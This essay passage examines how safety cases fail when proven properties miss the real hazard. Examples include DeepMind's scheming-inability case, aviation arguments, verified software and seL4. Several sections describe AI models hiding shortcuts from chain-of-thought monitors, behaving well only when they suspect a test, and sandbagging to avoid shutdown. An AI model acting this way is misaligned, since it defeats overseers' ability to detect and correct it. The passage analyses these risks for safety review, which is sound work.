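An outside team spent about four person-months on this case. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), looks for severe harm that required no stealth:

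- **CrowdStrike, 2024:** A faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- **Knight Capital, 2012:** A trading firm installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

In both cases, a single change went through a trusted channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that sum, so CrowdStrike is the better counterexample. Both events were accidents. They count directly against the claim in DeepMind's diagram, which covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. But much of the accompanying text is only about scheming, and a saboteur may have to hide more than a careless programmer does.

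DeepMind offered thin support for the linking claim, mainly a comparison with employees, whom normal oversight has kept from sabotaging the company unless they were exceptionally skilled. The reviewers call this an intuitive analogy and note that AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check.

DeepMind explained the intent of its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding for a research paper.

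Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They applied it to an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants Gemini to write software for its robots. They were surprised that the case didn't show that every path to harm needs stealth and situational awareness. An AI agent might, for example, act before its overseers can respond, or try thousands of configurations and stumble on a harmful one without understanding its situation. Safety engineers normally list the hazards and the paths to them first, then argue that each path is blocked. The team therefore organised RobotCorp's case around the paths to harm and added controls for them. This paper shares authors with the April paper, so its finding develops the earlier one but doesn't independently confirm it.

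The trial also showed what happens when someone cites a result against a different hazard:

| | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's needs |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Inside Google | RobotCorp's product development |
| Harm to exclude | Severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean over $1 billion or at least 100 deaths | A loss over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Oversight | Google's own | Whatever RobotCorp sets up |

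Even if DeepMind's case were flawless, RobotCorp could learn almost nothing from it about the risk of a robot killing one worker. The team's record of the trial lists "significant concerns identified on relevance" after the evaluation of DeepMind's case. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply safety cases that customers can build on, with written conditions of use, as suppliers of railway and car components do. They doubt that inability arguments will work for the most capable models much longer, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

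### Fewer visible shortcuts, more hidden ones

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever this written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it could learn to stop mentioning them. In the second case, the counts for 1,000 tasks might look like this:

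| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 200 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 100 | 220 |
| All shortcuts | 300 | 300 |

The shortcuts that the model mentions fall by 60 per cent, although it takes as many as before.

A safety case might cite the 60 per cent fall as evidence that a model is less likely to cheat unnoticed. The measurement would be correct, but the model would have become more likely to hide what it was doing. The evidence would be worse than irrelevant, because a reviewer who knew what caused the fall should raise their estimate of the hazard.

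The same 60 per cent fall could be a real improvement in another training run, if the model had stopped taking shortcuts. To tell which has happened, a developer needs a way to detect shortcuts that doesn't rely on the model's own account, such as checking the finished work.

### Tests that models recognise

A safety case that relies on tests assumes that the model will behave in use roughly as it did in the tests. The April review found this assumption weak in DeepMind's case, even if the model isn't deceptive. It divided a deployed system into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people in charge, but DeepMind had tested only the language model. Memory and retrieved documents can give a model information about its situation that it lacked during the tests. The review judged that the results moderately supported claims about the test tasks but only weakly supported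 claims about deployment.

The step becomes weaker still when a model can recognise a test. In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues listed among the unresolved defeaters that a model aware of its situation could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Let s be the share of tests in which a model suspects a test, b₁ its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and b₀ its rate when it doesn't. The testers then observe

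s·b₁ + (1 − s)·b₀

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of tests (s = 0.96), always behaves well when it does, and behaves badly a quarter of the time when it doesn't. It would behave badly in only 1 per cent of tests. If it rarely suspected a test in real use, the rate there would be close to 25 per cent.

All three values are invented. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave exactly as it would otherwise, but tests that raise this suspicion provide little evidence either way. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. Taken at face value, this result would support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3 per cent. If only 40 of those tests were free of suspicion, the same calculation gives a limit of about 7 per cent for the rate when the model does not suspect a test. This limit also assumes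 that the 40 tests resemble real use and that the model had no unexpressed suspicions during them.

Goemans and colleagues treated a related problem, sandbagging, as hypothetical in 2024. A model that sandbags does badly on purpose, perhaps to avoid being shut down. They suggested training the model further on examples of the task to bring out abilities it is hiding, but warned that this could fail if the examples were poor. The method also addresses only what a model can do, because training a model to behave in a particular way can't show a developer how it will choose to behave.

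In the debate sketch, by contrast, the developer continues to evaluate and train the agent on its real work after deployment, so the agent gains less by behaving well only in tests. But the developer learns of a bad action only after the agent has taken it, so this approach works only where a few bad actions can't do serious harm.

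## What reviewers found in an airspace safety case, and what they missed

An outside team noticed the weak linking claim in DeepMind's safety case. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports a smaller exercise in which two people looked for faulty reasoning in the same three safety cases. In the case where they found the most faults, the most common problem was evidence that had no bearing on the claim it was meant to support.

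### Three safety cases and two reviewers

Greenwell and colleagues began with eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow:

- **Reduced vertical separation:** EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, wanted to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, so that its airspace could hold more of them. The reviewers read nine pages of diagrams.
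- **Whole airspace:** This was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the airspace of all EUROCONTROL's member states. The reviewers read two pages of diagrams.
- **Opalinus Clay:** This case argued over 22 pages that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.

Two of the paper's authors read each case separately, marked any reasoning that looked faulty and noted why. They then pooled their notes and agreed which described real fallacies. They judged whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, not whether the systems were safe.

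In the reduced-separation case they agreed on 29 fallacies. A fallacy that both reviewers found counts once in the total:

| Fallacy | Meaning | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The premises don't suit the claim | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The evidence supports some other claim | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts the reader | 1 | 0 | 1 |
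| Fallacious use of language | The wording is ambiguous or misleading | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hasty inductive generalization | There is too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Omission of key evidence | Something essential is missing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | | 15 | 18 | 29 |

According to the paper, two thirds of the 29 were fallacies of relevance, in which a premise has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The first two rows account for 19 of the 29.

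### The flight-crew training claim

One claim in the case was that there is "sufficient direct evidence" that the design of the flight-crew training is valid. It had four premises:

```
CLAIM: There is sufficient direct evidence that the
       flight-crew training design is valid
 |
 +-- Three premises: various aspects of the training
 |                   programme have a specification
 |
 +-- One premise about whether the design is valid
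```

Only the last premise is relevant to the claim. Suppose the specification sets the course's length, topics and pass mark, but the course teaches pilots the wrong response when they drift from their assigned height. The three premises about specifications would still be true even though the training would be dangerous.

The three premises have a little value, because nobody can assess a course until it has been specified. But they add almost no support to the claim, and a reader who sees four lines of support may well think the claim is much stronger than it is.

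### One shared mistake out of fifteen

Reviewer A had 15 findings and reviewer B had 18, but they shared only four. Much of the difference comes from how they handled one repeated inference, which accounted for all but one of the 16 "wrong reasons" findings. Reviewer B marked every use, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. The table implies that reviewer A marked four uses, and that these are the four findings the reviewers shared.

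The figures look very different if the repeated inference counts as one mistake:

| | Every use counted | Repeated inference counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 15 | 12 |
| Reviewer B | 18 | 4 |
| Found by both | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 15 |
| Wrong reasons or wrong conclusion | 19 | 5 |

By this count, the reviewers agreed on one mistake out of 15. Each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reviewer A found a wider variety of fallacies because of a stronger background in logic.

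The share of "wrong reasons" and "wrong conclusion" findings also drops, from about two thirds to one third. The lower figure better reflects how often the writers made this mistake, while the higher one better reflects the damage, because each use of the bad inference leaves another claim unsupported.

The reviewers' findings overlapped so little that both probably missed other mistakes. Biologists use a similar overlap to estimate animal populations, and their method gives a rough total here. Reviewer B found one of the 12 mistakes that reviewer A found, which suggests that B noticed about one in 12 of all the mistakes. Since B found four, the total would be about 48. One shared finding is far too few for a reliable estimate, and a second would have halved the estimate to 24. The estimate is also too high if the reviewers tended to notice different kinds of mistake, as they seem to have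 done. Still, the true number could easily be well above the 15 they found between them.

The reviewers agreed more on the whole-airspace case, where they shared four of 14 findings. Both reviewers objected that its two arguments relied on the safety of the airspace's parts to show that the whole was safe. Neither argument covered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. The Wi-Fi proofs similarly did not cover how the handshake and the encryption work together.

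In the Opalinus Clay case, reviewer B found nothing wrong. Reviewer A reported three fallacies, but the two reviewers later agreed that one of them was sound reasoning, the only false alarm the paper records. Reviewer A had objected to an argument from a lack of contrary evidence. Such an argument is acceptable if someone has searched thoroughly for that evidence.

The study covers only three safety cases, too few to show how common these fallacies are, and the two reviewers had no answer key to check their findings against. Both airspace cases were preliminary, so their writers may have corrected some of the faults later. Neither reviewer specialized in the systems. An aviation trainer might have known, for example, that regulators approve a specification only after trying out the course. The three weak premises would then deserve more credit, although the safety case should have explained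 why.

Greenwell and colleagues later merged five general catalogues of fallacies into a list of 33 for safety engineers. One entry, oversimplification, covers evidence from a model that nobody has shown to match the real system. The inaccurate AI-written description of Etcd would be an example if a safety case relied on it. Greenwell's team considered sorting the list into fallacies of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, but found that extra evidence could often repair a fallacy of relevance or acceptability. Extra evidence can also repair many relevance gaps, including the one in the Wi-Fi handshake proof.

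### Errors that a proof checker accepts

*Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing all or part of a safety argument in a formal language, which could let a computer check for problems that people overlook. None of the papers had substantial evidence that this would help.

Graydon distinguishes formal from informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a flaw in the shape of an argument, such as using the conclusion as one of the premises. It remains visible if meaningless symbols replace all the words. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean, as in this argument about the fictional Desert Bank:

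The Desert Bank is a bank. A bank is next to a river. If X is a Z, and a Z is next to Y, then X is next to Y.

Therefore the Desert Bank is next to a river.
```

The conclusion passes a computer check because it follows from the three lines above it, but a human reader can see that the first line is about a business and the second is about the side of a river.

The three safety cases contained 45 fallacies of seven kinds. Graydon points out that none of the seven is strictly formal, and explains how each could get past a proof checker:

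| Fallacy | Number | What the checker can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | Whether a rule linking the premises to the claim is true |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 | What a symbol stands for in the world |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | Which evidence the claim needs |
| Red herring | 5 | Whether a rule that uses an irrelevant premise is true |
| Hasty inductive generalization | 4 | Whether a list covers every real case |
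| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | Whether the evidence supports the premise it is cited for |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | How the real parts affect one another |

The training claim shows how this works. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the premises about specifications, E the relevant premise and T the claim. A writer who formalises the argument has to add a rule:

S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ E ⟹ T

The checker will confirm that T follows from the premises and the rule. A person has to judge whether the rule is true, because that depends on facts about pilots and training. Formalising the argument helps here by putting the linking claim in writing, where a reviewer can object to it.

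Graydon also warns against having people review only the parts that remain in ordinary language. If engineers have measured how long a task takes when nothing interrupts it, for example, a reviewer can't tell whether that figure is good enough without seeing how the formal argument uses it.

None of this shows that formal fallacies are rare in safety cases. The 2006 reviewers may have overlooked some, and Graydon notes that nobody knew how well people spot them.

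### The case for formal arguments

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, gives a good reason to doubt human reviewers, which is that they might not notice a slight change that makes a sound safety case unsound. Real safety cases are very large, but their individual steps are simple, so computers are well suited to checking them. Rushby had also seen theorem provers find flaws in arguments that had seemed "cast iron".

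In a simplified form, the top of a formal safety case might look like this:

Appropriate(claim) ∧ (for every h in Hazards: Handles(system, h)) ⟹ Safe(system)

GoodDoc(hazard analysis) ⟹ Hazards = {H₁, H₂, H₃}

GoodDoc means reviewers have read a document and judged it adequate. Once they approve the hazard analysis, a theorem prover can confirm that the system is safe if the claim is appropriate and the system handles H₁, H₂ and H₃, but it can't detect a hazard H₄ that the analysts forgot. Rushby would leave people to identify the hazards, judge the documents and supply expert opinion, and hopes automation would give them more time to do so.

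A theorem prover can also list the premises that a proof used. This would show that the three weak training premises were unused if the rule didn't mention them, but they would appear essential if the writer had put them into the rule, as above.

Rushby and Graydon disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rushby accepted that formal checking is worthwhile only if unsound logic is a real threat in practice, and both called for experiments to test whether it is.

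In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose software that recognises six kinds of informal fallacy by their typical patterns. To detect the fallacy of composition, it would look for arguments that infer the whole is safe because its parts are, without a premise about how the parts interact. This could have caught the fault in the whole-airspace case. However, a writer could satisfy the software by adding a false premise that the parts don't interact.

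### Confidence scores

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods. They looked for examples where each method would give an implausible result, and found them for nine. For two of the remaining three, they had no worked example to reproduce, and for the third, the example was unsuitable.

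One method calculated confidence that a system is safe partly from confidence that its list of hazards is complete:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone who is almost certain that the analysts missed a hazard should not be 86 per cent confident in the system's safety.

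Another method gave a score of 0.80 to an argument covering 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with very poor evidence, the score fell only to 0.77. It fell to 0.08 when they then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, which changed neither the system nor the evidence about it.

A third method assessed a hazard log using several questions, including whether there was information on the competence of the people who wrote it. If two engineers with a long record of incompetence had written the log, the truthful answer would be yes, and the method could rate the log as highly trustworthy. This answer has its own relevance gap, because the existence of information about the engineers' competence doesn't show that they are competent.

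Three of the 12 methods ask an analyst to rate each piece of evidence without considering the claim it is meant to support. For a safety case that relies on a proof, this is the worst flaw in the methods. A correct, machine-checked proof would score very well, and if it were the only support for a claim, the claim could get the same score even if the proof were about something else.

These examples show that the methods can go badly wrong, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The methods' inventors had hardly tested this either. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts. When students judged the same conclusion from the same premises again, their answers typically moved by 0.6 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale, so human judgement is a rather unsteady standard for testing a formula.

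### Language models as reviewers

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models can help find flaws in safety arguments. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two such arguments and asked it for defeaters. One argument concerned the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beams, and the other concerned the battery of a small drone. Human analysts had already written 123 defeaters for the two arguments.

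The model fully matched more than half of these, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14 per cent. This is a good result for a model that had no further information about either system and was far weaker than 2026 models.

The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed matter more for relevance gaps than the ones it found. It had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider depended on equipment detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal could give a false indication. GPT-3.5 did not raise this question, which is about the linking claim.

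The model also generated five reasonable defeaters for the drone that the analysts had missed, including bird attacks. All five are ways the battery could run out early, not flaws in the reasoning. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites Graydon's finding that researchers often use "defeater" for such hazards and failures. A model could list these well and still fail to identify an irrelevant proof. Gohar and Lutz also report redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints, but give no false-alarm rate.

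Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review the whole argument in each of four cases, including one for a hospital infusion pump, against four criteria. With three prompt styles and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews. DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed out that the pump's case had no support for its claim about preventing overdoses. But all the models sometimes made things up, such as nonexistent parts of the argument.

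The models' average scores were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). But their agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Such a measure can understate agreement when most ratings are close together. The larger problem is that Yu and colleagues had no list of the real flaws in the four cases, so they couldn't calculate hit rates or false-alarm rates. Instead, one of the paper's authors rated the reviews for usefulness.

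In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated whether there was "any science behind the buzz". According to Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman concluded that the question needs more research.

Experimenters can measure both kinds of error by planting known flaws in some sound arguments and leaving others untouched, much as in Rushby's thought experiment. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports such a test on AI-written software, in which an AI auditor found 10 of 12 planted gaps in verified programs and accepted all 12 sound versions.

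*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a larger test, on scientific code. Eight models each reviewed 47 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. Each caught 31 to 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the harmless changes. The model that caught the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes. In two of its 46 correct rejections, it objected to something other than the planted defect.

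If that model performed equally well on a safety case with 100 steps, ten of them flawed, it would flag about 62 steps. Only about one in six of those would be flawed, so a person would still have to work out which ones.

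## How the cases compare

| Case | Property established | Object it is about | Hazard | Where the linking claim failed | How this came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw landing | Spoilers and reversers work only under set load and wheel-speed conditions | Braking logic | The aircraft runs off the runway | An aircraft on the runway didn't meet the conditions | Accident investigation |
| Wi-Fi handshake | An attacker can't learn the session key | A model of the handshake | A stranger reads Wi-Fi traffic | A device could install the same key twice | Researchers built an attack |
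| ACAS Xu | Single advisories are sensible in certain situations | Neural networks | Two aircraft nearly collide | A series of advisories can still lead to a collision | A search backwards from collisions |
| Image certificates | Small changes don't alter the label | An image classifier | A car passes a stop sign that someone has tampered with | Attackers can make large changes | Researchers asked what real attackers would do |
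| Prompt certificates | A filter rejects harmful requests with a few added tokens | A safety filter | A chatbot helps with a crime | Attackers can reword the request | Attacks that rely on meaning |
| No-crash proofs | The program never crashes on files under 64 MB | RISC-V test programs | A hospital's software shows the wrong scan | A decoder can return a wrong picture without crashing | The wording of the theorem |
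| Safe following distance | A car that responds properly never hits the one in front | A model of two cars | A car drives into a queue of traffic | The cameras may miss a car | The developers treated detection separately |
| Debate training | At equilibrium, answers match those of an ideal process | A training game | An AI agent sabotages research | Training may not reach the equilibrium | The safety case's writers listed the gap |
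| Stealth tests | The model did poorly on tests of stealth and situational awareness | A language model on its own | An AI system causes severe harm | Some severe harm needs no stealth | Outside review |
| Flight-crew training | The training programme has a specification | Documents | Pilots respond wrongly and aircraft come too close | A specification can describe bad training | Two reviewers read the case |

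Nobody exposed any of these gaps by rechecking a proof. In several rows, the people who established the property had already stated its limits.

### Six kinds of gap

The cases differ in how the property fails to match the hazard:

- **Wrong object.** The debate theorems are about a game, while the hazard comes from a trained agent. The weak premises about flight-crew training are about documents, not pilots.
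- **Wrong time span.** The ACAS Xu properties cover a single second, but a collision can develop over a minute or more.
- **Wrong class of threat.** An image certificate covers changes too small to see, and the attacker uses a sticker.
- **Parts without their combination.** Separate proofs covered the Wi-Fi handshake and the encryption, but not the step where one hands a key to the other.
- **Vacuous or weakened statement.** The AI-written theorem that began with 3ˣ = 5 held only because no natural number x satisfies that equation.
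- **Proxy in place of the harm.** At Warsaw, wheel load and wheel speed stood in for being on the runway. In a no-crash proof, the absence of crashes stands in for correct results.

Several cases fit two kinds. The model of the Wi-Fi handshake didn't define when a device installs a key, so that proof was also about the wrong object. A no-crash proof is also about the wrong object if the user's laptop has a different processor. DeepMind used stealth as a proxy for the ability to do harm, and it tested only the language model, not the whole deployed system.

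A statement can also become weak over time. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that when a proof fails, an organisation may weaken the specification until the proof passes. The change is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement.

A vacuous property can be relevant to one hazard but miss another. Regehr (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the core problem with formal verification is working out what was proved and whether it matters. Someone replied with a story about EverCrypt, a cryptographic library with a proof that it never used memory after freeing it. A team ran the library with only 32 MiB of memory and discovered that it never freed any. If the story is accurate, the proof ruled out the error it was meant to, but not running out of memory.

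Some related failures are better described as false assumptions, because the proof relied on something untrue. Examples are SmoothLLM's certificate, image certificates that ignore rounding, the safe-distance formula when the front car brakes harder than expected, and the Wi-Fi encryption proof when applied to devices that repeat packet numbers.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

All these cases involve a known or likely gap, so they can't show where verified systems usually fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched all of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar for bugs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense.

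The researchers read the code and specifications. They also ran the systems while a test program duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 in all:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before safely writing the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
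| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that programs had passed when the prover had in fact crashed |

Six of the shim-layer bugs could produce wrong results. Chapar's proof, for example, relied on the false assumption that communication was reliable, when its servers used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

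The other five, all in Verdi, only stopped servers from working. Verdi's proof concerns the correctness of answers, and a stopped server gives no answers, so the verified property can stay true throughout an outage. If the hazard is a hospital losing access to its records, this is a relevance gap. One of these crashes began in code generated from a verified function. The proof didn't cover stack memory, and the function ran out of it when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

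The specification bugs did no immediate damage. IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests, but the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification omitted this feature and that their definition of consistency didn't include it. Repeated requests are a problem for an application that makes payments, though not for one that only reads account balances.

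The other specification bug was in a check in a Chapar example program. If a post announced a new photo, the program should have checked that the photo was there. Instead, it checked again that the post was there, so the check could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, but found none in the verified systems. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were large products with many users and the verified ones were research prototypes. Still, finding no protocol bugs after a long, targeted search is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

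### CompCert and the code around its proof

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

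One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that much of its translation preserves the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs in its unverified front end that silently produced wrong code. One affected this comparison:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The bracketed part is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. The code CompCert generated evaluated it as false because the front end mishandled the sign of the numbers.

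Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. A certain instruction has a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it. The proof relied on the false assumption that the processor could accept any number in that field.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had caused some of the trouble. Yang and colleagues tested the early-2011 development version for about six years of processor time and found no case in which it produced wrong code. They had found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler they tested, where programs are rearranged to run faster. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result provides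 little evidence about those features.

### A dispute over verified cryptography

Newer evidence from cryptographic software makes the verified parts look less reliable. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code. One of these nine caused real decryption failures in Signal, and another could cause a nonce to be reused, the same danger as in the Wi-Fi attack.

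The other four were in verified specification and proof code. They included a wrong constant and a missing step in the specification of an encryption method. A program that matched such a specification exactly would be wrong, so the verified material itself needed correcting.

In February, Cryspen's Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found bugs in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", disputed this. They may disagree partly about whether a specification counts as verified code. The distinction hardly matters for a safety case, because a mistake in either the specification or the code can harm users.

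Bhargavan also gives a longer record for HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the only about 1,800 lines of unverified C code that connect the library to particular computers. This is a developer's own account, but it fits what Fonseca's team found.

A proof can be useful even when it uncovers no serious bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities and attributes this to the language's existing tests. Each verified function now has a proof that rules out the targeted faults for every input within the proof's scope. The project also found missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation, which could have misled programmers using the library.

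### seL4 and the information that timing reveals

The developers of seL4, the verified operating system kernel, publish a list of what could still go wrong. A kernel controls which parts of the computer each program may use. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs rely on these conditions, among others:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, with a similar amount for other processors.
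- The hardware behaves as the model predicts.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the confidentiality proof, the hardware model includes every relevant way for information to flow.

The developers say they know the last condition is false. The proof covers information that one program could store in the kernel for another to read, but not information carried by timing.

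Timing can leak a secret through a cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. If one program fills much of the cache, the next program has to fetch more of its data from slower memory, so it gets less done in its turn. Its progress can be used to work out how much of the cache the first program used.

For *The Last Mile* (2014), Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of timing measurements on seL4. On one ARM processor, a program could send 2,400 bits a second to another through the cache, fast enough to leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in less than half a second. The researchers then divided the large cache between the programs and cleared the smaller ones whenever the processor switched programs. About 25 bits a second still got through, enough to leak the key in just over 40 seconds.

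In this experiment, the sending program leaked information on purpose. Ge, Yarom and colleagues note in *Time Protection* (2019) that a program that leaks by accident generally does so far more slowly. But a slow leak can still be serious if the secret is short and stays in use for years, as a web server's key may.

The measurements are consistent with the confidentiality proof, which rules out leaks through stored data. The proof therefore partly covers the hazard that one program learns another's secret, but it doesn't cover a hazard defined as a timing leak. A buyer can learn this from the published assumptions without discovering the attack.

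### Gaps that a richer model can close

Researchers are now trying to extend the seL4 proofs to timing. Ge and colleagues built protections into the kernel that clear or divide the hardware that programs share. Clearing a cache can itself leak information, because it takes longer if the previous program changed more data, so the kernel has to wait out the longest possible clearing time. These protections worked only as far as the hardware allowed, because existing processors lacked some of the necessary features.

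*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the proof is still in progress and depends on new hardware. A RISC-V processor developed with ETH Zürich now has the missing features. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, the group hopes to avoid reasoning about time directly and plans to prove that the kernel correctly divides or resets everything that could affect timing, which is much closer to the properties the group has already proved.

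Sison also describes a gap between seL4's specification and its manual. Programmers rely on the manual to learn what a request to the kernel will do, but nobody has proved that the specification matches those descriptions. Requests that wait for another program are difficult to verify because any number of unrelated events can happen before they finish. Proofs for some of these requests are almost complete.

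Researchers closed the Wi-Fi gap in much the same way, by adding key installation and packet counters to the model. Adding the laws of flight produced proofs for ACAS Xu at some speeds. In all these cases, researchers could state the hazard formally, such as an attacker learning a key or two aircraft coming within a certain distance of each other. The hard part was building a model that included the events leading up to the hazard.

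A more detailed model doesn't help when nobody can define the harm, as with an AI agent's subtle sabotage of research or the many ways to tamper with a stop sign. Researchers can prove narrower properties, but those proofs don't cover the rest of the hazard.

Security has a similar problem with decisions about whom to trust. Suppose a company's specification treats every message from a supplier's server as genuine. Even if the company proved that its software follows this rule, an attacker who took over the server could still send it false orders. *After Cheap Discovery* observes that a proof will preserve this kind of mistake. Writing the specification at least forces the company to state whom it trusts, so someone can object before the software is in use.

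## Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can look for a relevance gap with six checks. These mostly involve examining the hazard and the wording of the theorem, so the reviewer rarely has to follow the proof line by line. Every check has weaknesses, but some catch problems that others miss.

All six checks use the same invented example. A company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database. The agent sends its commands through a gateway, a small program that can pass them on or hold them back. The company's safety case contains a machine-checked proof that no deletion runs without a person's approval. The hazard is permanent data loss. The company estimates the probability of such a loss at 0.002 a month, or about once in 42 years. Its target is 0.0001 a month, or about once in 830 years.

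### 1. Describe the hazard before reading the proof

The reviewer first writes down the hazard and how it could happen. Someone who already knows that the proof concerns deletions will tend to think of data loss as deletion. A good description is "customer records are gone and nobody can restore them". It doesn't mention delete commands or approvals, so it also covers records that a faulty program has scrambled.

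A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from the hazard to its causes. OR joins causes that are each enough on their own, and AND joins causes that have to occur together:

```
Customer records are gone and nobody can restore them
 |
 OR
 |
 +-- Direct deletion (10%)
 |     The agent deletes the wrong records
 |     AND no backup still holds them
 |
 +-- Faulty migration (50%)
 |     A change to the database's structure damages records
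 |     AND the good backups expire before anyone notices
 |
 +-- Overwritten backups (25%)
 |     The agent saves new files over the backups
 |     AND a disk failure destroys the live records
 |
 +-- Leaked credentials (15%)
       The agent writes the database password in a public log
       AND an outsider destroys both records and backups
```

Each percentage is one path's share of the risk. Analysts multiply probabilities joined by AND if the causes are independent, and add those joined by OR if the events are rare. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong records in 2 per cent of months, and in 1 per cent of those cases no backup holds them. Direct deletion then contributes a probability of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a month, a tenth of the total.

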